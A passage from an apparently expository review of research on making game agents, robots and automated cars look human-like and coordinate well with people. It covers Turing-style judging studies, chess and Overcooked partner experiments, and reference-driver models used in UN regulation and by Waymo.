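In games that involve aiming and fighting, it is hard to tell which cue gave a bot away. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin et al., 2021) used a simpler task, in which a player only has to reach a goal in a 3D game. Judges watched two videos, chose the one with the more human-like movement, gave their reasons and said how certain they were. They identified the human players more often than chance against each of two trained agents, although both agents reliably reached the goal.

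In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) found that those agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than a viewer would expect. The researchers trained a new agent with a penalty for each fault and gave it six sizes of turn in each direction instead of three, so that it could steer more smoothly. The penalty for slowness acts as a lower limit on speed, which shows that making an agent look human can mean speeding it up as well as holding it back.

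The researchers then collected hundreds of judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Judges could still tell the two older agents from people, but couldn't reliably do so with the new one. After training, all three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so a difference in skill can't explain the result. When the judges explained their choices, they mentioned the same broad characteristics for both human-like and machine-like movement, and based their decision on whether a characteristic was present or absent.

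Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly from chance. This is clearer than comparing percentages by eye, but it makes a small study easier to pass than a large one. Being right in 58 cases out of 100 isn't significantly different from chance, while being right in 580 out of 1,000 clearly is, although the accuracy is the same. A stricter test would set a tolerable accuracy in advance, say 55%, and pass the agent only if the data rule out anything higher.

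The wording of the question also matters. The researchers asked judges which video looked more like how people navigate in reality, because they wanted a convincing character and were not trying to deceive anyone about who controlled it. A judge who takes the question literally might mark down a human player for cutting corners in a way only gamers do.

Human judges are slow, so Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to do the judging, and these agreed well with people when comparing human players with trained agents. Świechowski and Ślęzak propose using such a program for quality control during development. A developer starts with weak bots that the program correctly identifies as bots, and improves them until it classifies one as human. The developer then retrains the program on the bots it misclassified and repeats the process. Retraining is essential because a bot improved against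 a fixed judge may pass only because of a flaw in that judge. Even after several rounds, people should do the final check.

### Habits that serve no purpose

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, studied everyday behaviour, such as preparing dinner or cleaning a house. Their system, GEMS, uses a language model to propose actions that serve the current goal. A second component responds to cues with habits, drawn from 571 that the researchers compiled from psychological studies and other sources. One agent wiped the dishes and then fixed its hair with wet hands. Another, told to clean the house, sat on the sofa first.

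In blind comparisons, 53 people read sequences of actions and 41 watched 3D animations. Each person judged all 15 pairings of six sources, which included recorded human behaviour and a version of GEMS without habits. The table shows how often people chose each source as the more human-like.

| | Written sequences | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, against all others | 66.0% | 74.6% |
| GEMS, against all others | 62.6% | 67.8% |
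| GEMS without habits, against all others | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| GEMS against real people | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| GEMS against GEMS without habits | 66.0% | 68.3% |

As with the MAQ videos, the direct comparison with people is more informative than the overall rates. Against people, GEMS won 23 of 53 judgements on the written sequences and 19 of 41 on the animations. Both results could occur if judges can't tell the difference, but also if they prefer the real person about two times in three. The study used only ten examples from each source, so a few odd or charming ones could have shifted the percentages.

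The advantage of habits is better established, since the full system beat the version without them about two to one in both groups. More habits weren't always better, however. When Bao and colleagues had a language model score the written sequences, agents whose actions were 41% habitual scored 84 out of 100. Raising the share to 56% by weakening the agents' concern for their goals reduced the score to 77. But agents with the same 56% scored 88 when the extra habits came from a heavy mental load. A habit seems to look human when something in the situation explains it, so a designer can't make an agent believable just by adding random idle movements. These scores came from the language model, though, and the researchers checked its agreement with human judges only on a ranking of a few whole systems.

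### How the three references look to observers

None of these studies directly compared typical, expert and extreme limits, so some common beliefs about how human or fair an agent looks under each are still guesses.

Observers would probably take an agent that performs at the human record for a machine, because few of them have ever seen a person do what it can do. UTˆ2's designers acted on this belief when they made its aim worse. But BotPrize didn't include a version of UTˆ2 with perfect aim, so UTˆ2's rating doesn't show how much the limit helped. An agent limited only by the human record might also look quite normal if it rarely performed at that limit, though an agent that gains from speed will keep performing at it.

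Some evidence supports using an expert as the reference human, but only when viewers know the game. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a bot for the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* that learned its movement from data. Evaluators watched videos of four kinds of player and ranked them by how well they matched expected human behaviour. Real players ranked first and the learned bot second, ahead of a bot with hand-written rules and a commercial bot. Expert viewers noticed that the learned bot practised "trading", or killing an enemy who is busy fighting a teammate.

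Expert play may look odd to novices. Someone who had never played the game would probably not recognise trading as teamwork, and might see only a player who always turns up at a convenient moment. To test this, researchers would have to show the same expert movement to beginners and professionals and compare their verdicts.

The typical reference avoids impossible feats, but an agent held to the average at every moment may look mechanical. GEMS partly supports this, because people found the agent without habits less human even though it wasn't too fast or too skilled. But the habits it lacked were purposeless actions, and GEMS didn't test variation in timing. We can reasonably infer that judges would also notice a perfectly regular reaction time, at least if they watched for long enough.

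### A survey on fairness

Whether an opponent plays fairly is a different question from whether it looks human. In one early attempt to study fairness, Korzekwa ran an informal survey about the AlphaStar matches in early 2019 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI. He recruited his Facebook friends, his colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook. He received 22 answers and discarded two because the respondents had failed an attention check.

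The remaining respondents thought the matches had unfairly favoured AlphaStar. They rated the importance of 12 possible influences on the games against MaNa from 1 to 5. Peak actions per minute and control of the camera received the highest ratings, while the choice of map and of professional player received the lowest. Everyone considered AlphaStar's control of individual units in combat important.

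This survey is weak evidence about what players find fair. Five of the respondents had ties to AI Impacts, and respondents' self-rated expertise in StarCraft II averaged 4.6 out of 10. They were also judging famous matches that other people had played, while AlphaStar's speed was being widely argued about online, so their answers may partly repeat that argument. Giving more weight to the experts hardly changed the averages, but 20 people are too few for that check to show much.

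The camera is an example of how a perceived advantage may differ from a real one. Respondents put it among the two most important factors, yet DeepMind found that an agent with a camera was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map. Korzekwa still thought the wider view was probably a significant advantage, partly because the agent didn't have to spend actions on looking around. DeepMind's finding and Korzekwa's view could both be right if the camera mattered more against people than against other agents. Designers can use a survey to learn what players will complain about, but not to measure how many games the agent would lose without the feature.

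A controlled experiment would be much more useful. People could play an agent without knowing its reaction delay or accuracy, which would vary independently from match to match. After each match they would say whether they thought the opponent was human and whether it had an unfair advantage. The delay at which players stop calling the agent a machine may well be shorter than the delay at which they stop calling it unfair. The researchers would also need to record who won, since people who have just lost are more likely to find fault with their opponent.

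### Believable and still unfair

An agent can look strange without gaining an advantage from what makes it look strange. The navigation agents all reached the goal in the same time, so none would be a fairer opponent than another in a race, but only one passed for human. On the StarCraft ladder, players recognised AlphaStar by its lack of control groups, although its speed was unremarkable.

The reverse, an agent that looks human but has an unfair advantage, is more worrying for players. Korzekwa expected DeepMind to choose a realistic speed for the ladder because superhuman play would have given the agent away in a blind test. Blind testing gives developers a good reason to limit an agent's advantages, but only those that opponents can see. A bot in a shooting game might receive every enemy's position from the game, including those behind walls. If it walks to the right corner, looks around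 first and occasionally misses, it can look entirely human while using information that no human has.

Test conditions that suit judges can also hide a bot's advantage. BotPrize set weapon damage to 40% of normal, so a fight took about two and a half times as many hits. Quick, accurate shots at the start of a fight therefore mattered less than in the normal game, where fights against the same believable bot might be much more one-sided.

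A spectator can watch every shot and still miss an agent's advantage if it is small. In a hypothetical duel, two players take turns to shoot, a coin toss decides who goes first, and the first hit wins. A person hits 48% of the time and a bot 55%, which is well within human range. The bot wins about 55% of the duels and has a 79% chance of winning more than half of a 100-duel match. A spectator sees only about 100 shots from each player in that match, but would need about 800 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy with an ordinary statistical test.

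## Experiments with human partners: typical against expert behaviour

Unlike a spectator, a human partner has to act at the same time as the agent and rely on its next move. Wrong guesses also do more harm in a team than in a contest. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points, but the team gets 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake. A competing agent can therefore assume that people play perfectly and do no worse than it expects, while agents and humans on a team need to know how their partners actually behave.

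### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if someone who knows the goal would have expected that movement. It is legible if someone who sees the movement can work out the goal. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{movement}) = \frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{movement} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

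Predictability depends on the first factor on the right, and legibility on the whole left-hand side.

Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups, each equally likely, and people who reach for the same cups start as follows.

| Start of the movement | Reaching for the right cup | Reaching for the left cup | Chance that the goal is the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 60% | 60% | 50% |
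| Curving right | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Curving left | 10% | 30% | 25% |

People typically start by moving straight ahead, so that is the most predictable way for a robot to start, but it doesn't show a partner which cup the robot is heading for. A robot heading for the right cup makes its goal clearer by curving right, although only half as many people do this. Dragan and colleagues confirmed experimentally that predictability and legibility (how clearly a movement reveals its goal) can conflict.

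The formula seems to favour ever wider curves because they point more clearly to one cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the robot could depart from the expected movement. Exaggeration helped novice users recognise the robot's goal within that limit but made them less confident beyond it. A likely reason is that the formula treats only the two cups as possible goals, whereas someone who sees a very wide swing may conclude that the robot is reaching for neither.

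Both properties seem to help in practice. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested them in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and reports better performance and more trust and comfort. Copying a typical person is therefore a good start when the partner already knows the agent's goal, but when the partner doesn't, the agent should deliberately depart slightly from typical behaviour.

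### Whose moves people expect in chess

Online chess can be used to measure predictability on a large scale. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of a program called Maia to predict people's moves on the website Lichess, where the mean rating is 1525. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100 band to the 1900 band. They then tested how often each version chose the move a person had played, using 10,000 new games per band.

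The researchers compared Maia with weakened versions of two strong engines. They limited how deeply Stockfish could search through possible continuations. For Leela, which learned by playing itself, they used versions from earlier in training.

| Program | Highest match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
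| Maia trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |

Weakening Stockfish did not make it play like a weak person. Even at a search depth of 1, its moves matched those of 1900-rated players best, and its match rate was lower at depth 5 than at depth 1 or 15. An engine limited to a typical player's results therefore still makes moves that a typical player would not.

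The choice between human and engine play mattered more than the choice of human. The version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players matched 46% of the moves made by 1100-rated players, about five points below the best rate of the version trained on 1100-rated players. Stockfish at depth 15 matched only about 36% of the same players' moves. The two versions of Maia agreed with each other on 65% of moves, so people of quite different strength share many habits.

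The test measures how well an agent predicts people, but a human partner has to predict the agent. The two are the same if the partner expects the agent to do what the partner would do, but they differ once the partner has learned the agent's habits.

Maia's predictions also show why a predictable agent differs from a faithful copy of a population. Suppose that in one position 50% of people play one move, 30% another and 20% a third. An agent that always plays the most common move matches a randomly chosen person 50% of the time, while an agent that chooses moves in human proportions matches only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Distribution matching would produce the second agent, which is more believable, but a partner would prefer the first.

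Later work has made the skill level easier to adjust and has begun to model timing. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one model for all skill levels and tests whether its predictions stay coherent from one level to the next. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), models people's moves, how long they ponder and when they resign. Timing can matter as much as the choice of action when an agent partners with a person on a real-time task.

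### A strong engine with a weak partner

An engine that matches a weak player's moves also plays weakly. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) looked for strong engines that a weak partner could still follow. In their tag-team chess, each side had a senior and a junior who could not consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them played it. The junior was the weakest Maia, trained on players rated 1100, at about the 20th percentile. The opposing team had Leela as its senior and the same kind of junior.

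The researchers built three seniors. The first is Maia with a search added, so it looks ahead through the moves a weak player would make. The second looks two moves ahead (one by each side) and averages over the coin tosses that decide who plays them. The third is Leela with extra training in tag-team games. All three beat Leela's team. The second did best, with 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. In ordinary chess against Leela, it scored 14%.

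The averaging engine, the senior player on the stronger team, lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its junior lost only 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's junior.

Part of this gain came from setting traps for the opposing junior rather than helping its own junior. The further-trained Leela showed no immediate helping effect. The juniors were also programs that imitate people, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work.

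In a second format, "hand and brain" chess, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move. Maia with search won the most points, about 60%, although its choices of piece made its own partner's moves slightly worse. It gained by making the game harder for the other team. A high team score is therefore weak evidence that a partner finds the agent predictable.

Strong human players make similar concessions. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who said that as the brain he often chooses moves he considers inferior because they suit a weaker hand. An expert reference taken from Nakamura's ordinary games would not include these concessions.

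### Overcooked: training with people and training with everyone

Experiments with real people have mostly used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. Both receive the same reward. The cooks can block each other, and some kitchens force them to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with one of three agents in five kitchens. One agent had trained with copies of itself, another with a population of other agents, and the third with a program that imitated recorded human players.

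The agent trained with the imitator earned more reward overall than either of the other two agents (p = 0.01 or lower in each comparison). It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. The agents that had not encountered human behaviour in training did not adapt well to their partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

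Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the imitator's "typical" cook was not quite typical. The exclusion is understandable with only 12 to 17 usable recordings per kitchen, but it meant that the agent's training partners did not represent some of the players who would most need a patient teammate.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a different set of training partners. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-skilled and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 versions, a method they call fictitious co-play. For comparison, they trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. The table gives the soups delivered per game with simulated partners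 that neither agent had trained with.

| Partner | Trained with all skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with weak partners helped even when the new partner was skilled. An agent trained only with experts apparently learns their particular routines, which differ from those of other experts.

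The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and, after every two games, said which partner was better. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup (p < 0.001 against every other agent), and people preferred it to all the others. As before, including the weaker partners in training made a clear difference.

One of the losing agents had trained with an imitator of people, as in the earlier study. That imitator had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so the result doesn't show that human recordings are useless. People also preferred the winning agent to one trained with a population of agents, although the two delivered similar amounts of soup, so the score doesn't capture everything that makes a good partner.

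Although the winning agent was trained without people, it shared an important habit with them. In kitchens with two pots, people and the winning agent used both about equally, while the other agents favoured one. The winning agent also moved more than the others, and some participants noticed that certain partners went around them.

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners of different skill levels, but they all pursue the same goal, so they don't reflect how much people's goals vary. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both tomatoes and onions, where the person prefers to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

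An expert human partner is a useful yardstick for AI agents. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that people in a user study of the ring-shaped kitchen scored 3.25 on average with an expert human. Only one agent, CoMeDi, which had trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, did significantly better (p = 0.045). The researchers also examined 5,000 situations that CoMeDi met with real users, and 2,349 fitted a single convention with a probability above 50%. In the rest, no single convention described the play well, so a designer who had picked the most common one would have missed much of what people did.

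### Hanabi: conventions instead of speed

In the card game Hanabi, which doesn't depend on reflexes, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A hint is much more useful if it has an agreed meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to say that the newest card was playable, which no human newcomer would guess. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero out of a possible 25 when they played together.

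Rule-based agents follow conventions that people already use. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score such an agent had reached with people was 15, compared with 17 for pairs of people on an online platform. It adds that people still regarded rule-based agents as better teammates, although learned agents had begun to play slightly better. The preference makes sense if players value knowing what a hint means enough to accept a slightly lower score.

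An agent can also be predictable without following human conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) includes an agent that acts almost entirely on information the game itself provides, without looking for hidden meaning in its partner's actions. A newcomer can understand such an agent from the rules alone, but an experienced player may be frustrated when it ignores a hint that any regular player would understand.

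Researchers need to ask about more than the score to find out what people value in a partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this, based partly on a study in which 94 people each played two games with a person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. This design lets researchers compare an agent whose behaviour is derived from human play with one that only learned to work with such a partner.

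### A shared spacecraft and partners with human delays

The lunar lander experiment by Simmons and colleagues is the most direct attempt to build human limits into training partners. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The researchers trained 45 simulated partners with reaction delays from the laboratory ranges described earlier, then fixed the partners' behaviour and trained a new agent to fly with them.

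A single random number p between 0 and 1 sets both of a partner's thresholds for noticing a change:

$$w_{\text{angle}} = 0.045 + 0.035\,p, \qquad w_{\text{speed}} = 0.07 + 0.04\,p$$

A partner that is good at noticing tilt is therefore equally good at noticing speed. This simple joint limit prevents the program from combining one person's ability to notice tilt with another's ability to notice speed. However, it assumes a perfect correlation between the two, so it also leaves out people who are good at one and poor at the other.

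To check the partners against people, the researchers asked 20 newcomers from their department and its circle to play ten solo games each. They measured 22 features of play, such as how long players held a key, and compared the groups with a statistic called energy distance:

$$D = 2\,d_{AB} - d_{AA} - d_{BB}$$

d_AB is the average difference between a random member of group A and a random member of group B, and d_AA and d_BB are the averages for two random members of the same group. Subtracting d_AA and d_BB keeps a varied group from looking distant merely because its own members differ. D is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

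The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for agents with no human limits. Two random halves of the human sample were 1.19 apart on average, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 3.03. The limits made play more human, but the constrained partners were still about 3.5 times as far from people as the two halves were from each other. That ratio is rough because each half had only ten people, but the finding that the constrained partners were closer to people than the unconstrained agents looks reliable.

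The averages below show where the differences lie. Standard deviations between players are in brackets.

| | People | Constrained partners | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms (80) | 280 ms (98) | 47 ms (9) |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms (171) | 353 ms (49) | 98 ms (42) |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 (0.25) | 1.62 (0.42) | 6.12 (2.97) |
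| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms (132) | 131 ms (47) | 146 ms (77) |
| Time with no key pressed | 45% (8) | 31% (13) | 45% (6) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

The constrained partners corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took, and slightly faster than the agents without limits. Their processing and movement delays total 140 to 190 ms, so their average of 131 ms is too short to be a pure reaction. They probably began many corrections early, because the program hid small changes in tilt but gave them the exact speed of rotation. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could work out the hidden angle from that speed.

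Limits from the laboratory can therefore produce an agent that is too fast for ordinary players. A newcomer has to notice the tilt, work out which thruster corrects it and decide whether to correct it. The delay ranges cover only part of this process. The agents had also practised for millions of steps.

The constrained partners also differed from one another less than people did on 11 of the 22 features, including tilt correction, main-engine presses and score, and more than people did on the other 11, which mostly concerned how often they pressed keys. Some people in the pilot usually landed and others rarely did, but reaction delays and eyesight alone did not reproduce this difference.

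Simmons and colleagues then compared their new agent with three others, each trained with partners from a different source: a mixed population, fictitious co-play, or a single partner that learned alongside it. They trained ten copies of each kind of agent and paired them with unfamiliar partners from all four sources, in 96,000 games.

| Agent's training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
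|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Mixed population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The new agent's large rise in the top row started from a low score, because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to fly with. A fairer comparison between two agents uses only partners from sources that neither had trained with. On that comparison, the new agent was 4.5 points behind the mixed-population agent and 4.0 ahead of the fictitious co-play agent, but neither difference is significant. It was clearly ahead only of the agent that had learned alongside one partner.

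These results are for simulated partners. As of October 2026, the test with people had not yet taken place. In that test, 100 participants will each play 20 games with every kind of agent and 40 games alone. It should show whether rankings from simulated partners hold for people, which matters for much of the research on cooperation.

### Acting typically or training with typical partners

The lander agent has no human delays, but its training partners do. Designers can easily blur this distinction when they say that a partner should be "based on typical people", which could describe either the agent or the partners it trains with. The evidence supports these two ideas to different degrees.

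Carroll and colleagues tested both versions with a simulated human partner. The imitator, which acted typically, generally did at least as well as the agents trained without human data, but it did worse than the agent that had trained with an imitator and was free to act differently. The researchers did not pair the plain imitator with real people, so this comparison comes only from simulation. Still, it fits the chess results, where the best senior made moves that suited a weak player without playing like one.

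An agent that acts typically also makes typical mistakes. In tag-team chess, the juniors lost between 3.4 and 4.2 percentage points of winning chance per move in the averaging engine's games, about three times as much as the seniors. An engine that copied the juniors would lose far more than the 0.21 points that the averaging engine gave up to help its partner. A partner may well foresee a common mistake, but the mistake still hurts the team's result.

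Hamade and colleagues found that chess engines designed for a 1900-rated junior partner always worked with an 1100-rated one, but engines designed for the 1100-rated partner sometimes failed with the 1900-rated one. They suggest that engines built for weak partners take risks to set traps for weak opponents, and that stronger players don't fall for them. A designer who doesn't know the partner's level might therefore train the agent with a partner somewhat above the middle. Strouse and colleagues' results are a reason not to go as high as experts, and training across a range of levels avoids having to choose one.

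Skill alone does not fully describe a partner, either. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100-rated Maia, and used it as a junior partner. Engines trained to play with one of these two partners lost when paired with the other. Differences in style between individual humans mattered less. When paired with programs imitating 23 individual Lichess players, an engine that relied on the generic Maia nearest in rating scored a median of 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23.

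People also adapt to an agent over time, which weakens the case for typical behaviour. Some of Carroll and colleagues' participants worked out that a stubborn agent always took the same route with the soup, so they kept out of its way. A consistent but odd agent may become a good partner after an hour. The experiments above barely test this, because most people spent only a few minutes with each agent. Familiar behaviour from the start matters more when a stranger meets the agent only once, as another driver does at a junction.

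In a direct test, researchers would pause the game at random moments and ask people what their partner will do next. They could separately vary how the agent acts, whom it trained with and how skilled the human is, and see how the guesses improve over several sessions. An agent that acts like an average person might do badly among experienced Hanabi players or practised *Overcooked* pairs.

Designers can also make an agent predictable without changing how it acts. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows and icons to the *Overcooked* screen to show where a separate program predicts the agent will go over its next few steps. This suits a kitchen seen from above, but someone landing a spacecraft in ten seconds may have no attention to spare for the arrows.

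## Automated driving: a reference driver in regulation and in traffic

Other road users have to guess what an automated car will do next. Driving is also a rare case in which regulators have had to describe the reference human in numbers. The resulting limit is mainly a minimum standard, so the car is allowed to react faster than any person can.

### A competent and careful driver in four steps

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. An annex divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones, depending on whether a simulated "competent and careful human driver" could avoid the crash. It offers two models of that driver. When another car cuts in from the next lane, the simpler one, which I will call the fixed-delay model, works as follows:

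1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

The driver never steers away, and brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds.

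Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h and a car doing 72 km/h starts to move into its lane, so the gap closes at v = 10 metres per second. With a total delay t_d, a build-up time t_r and full braking b, the driver avoids a crash if the gap at step 1 is at least

$$g_{\min} = v\,t_d + \left(v\,t_r - \tfrac{1}{6}\,b\,t_r^2\right) + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t_r\right)^2}{2b}$$

The three terms are the distances lost during the delay, the build-up and full braking. With the regulation's values they come to 11.5, 5.5 and 3.9 metres, or about 21 metres in total, so the crash counts as unpreventable if the other car starts to cut in 20 metres ahead. The table shows what happens if the delay is 0.3 seconds shorter or longer.

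| Delay before braking | Gap needed | Result with a gap of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 s | 18 m | No crash |
| 1.15 s (regulation) | 21 m | Crash at a closing speed of 14 km/h |
| 1.45 s | 24 m | Crash at a closing speed of 28 km/h |

Each tenth of a second of delay uses up a metre, so cutting the delay to 1.05 seconds would be just enough to make this crash preventable. The limit is a minimum standard, so a slower reference driver makes it easier for the manufacturer to meet.

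According to the regulation, the values reflect attentive drivers "with ADAS" (driver-assistance systems), so the reference is partly a tool-assisted human. The regulation gives no source for the individual numbers.

It also sets a separate requirement for the system, which can be stricter than the human model. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line, provided that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, that threshold is 1.18 seconds. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second out of a 3.5-metre lane, the time to collision at that point is 1.23 seconds. The system must therefore avoid a crash that is unpreventable under the fixed-delay model. The annex notes that an automated system may prevent some crashes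 that people cannot.

The second model, which I will call the anticipation model, predicts whether the other car will close the sideways gap before the automated car has passed it. After 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² for comfort and 6 m/s² in an emergency. Suppose the slower car is still 60 metres ahead and drifts towards the line at 0.3 metres per second. It would cover the 1.7 metres between the two cars' sides in 5.7 seconds, while the automated car would need 6.9 seconds to get past, if both cars are 4.5 metres long. The anticipation model therefore brakes at 4 m/s². The fixed-delay model, which is supposed to represent the same competent and careful person, does nothing because the time to collision is six seconds.

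### The two models against real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. The recordings came from an American study that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case another car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers simulated each event without the driver's braking and let each model respond instead.

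| | Fixed-delay model | Anticipation model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the real driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of those events in which it braked later | 79% | 26% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The fixed-delay model failed in three of those 24, all of which involved the other car moving sideways quickly. People respond sooner when a threat develops fast, but the model's delay is always 1.15 seconds. Braking half a second sooner and just as hard would reduce the gap needed in the worked example from 21 metres to 16.

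The anticipation model avoided every crash, but sometimes by reacting to things that people sensibly ignore. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. If the model were used as a benchmark, a crash could be classed as preventable merely because the model had already slowed for a harmless wobble.

It is unclear whether these volunteers were competent and careful drivers. Two thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders. The original study also found most events by looking for hard braking, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. But the researchers left out events to which distraction had contributed. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is probably closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to careful ones. If they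 are right, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people, and the fixed-delay model is too lenient. They tested only 38 events, all of them cut-ins, so they can say less about how lenient the model is than about whether it is too lenient.

### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, uses a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the company's software with this driver in simulated conflicts that someone else has started. The response times come from a statistical model of people who were looking at the road when the conflict began:

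$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the situation takes to develop into a clear threat. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.5, the driver responds after 0.65 seconds to a conflict that develops in half a second, and after 1.4 seconds to one that takes two seconds. Unlike the fixed-delay model, this model accounts for urgency.

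Waymo can make its test stricter by lowering the parameter *a*, which shortens every response by the same amount. The paper compares this to choosing a different percentile of the human population. A single number therefore determines whether the reference driver is typical or expert, although here Waymo, the company being tested, sets that number.

None of these drivers is neatly *typical*, *expert* or *idealised*. NIEON can respond to each conflict as quickly as an ordinary person, so its speed is typical, but its attention is idealised because no ordinary person is always watching the right part of the road. The fixed-delay driver is never distracted either, but it responds to urgent cut-ins more slowly than fairly ordinary people do. The anticipation model describes an idealised driver who worries about what might go wrong. None of them is based on measurements of expert drivers.

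*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean handling the car well in a critical situation. It also warns that a driver who is too careful makes an automated car less useful as transport.

### The legal standard in late 2026

The UN has since written rules for automated driving in general, but they do not define the reference driver numerically. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules, which a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026, require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's.

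There are two legal instruments because countries belong to different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation. The forum's vote establishes it, but each country then has to bring it into national law, as explained in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

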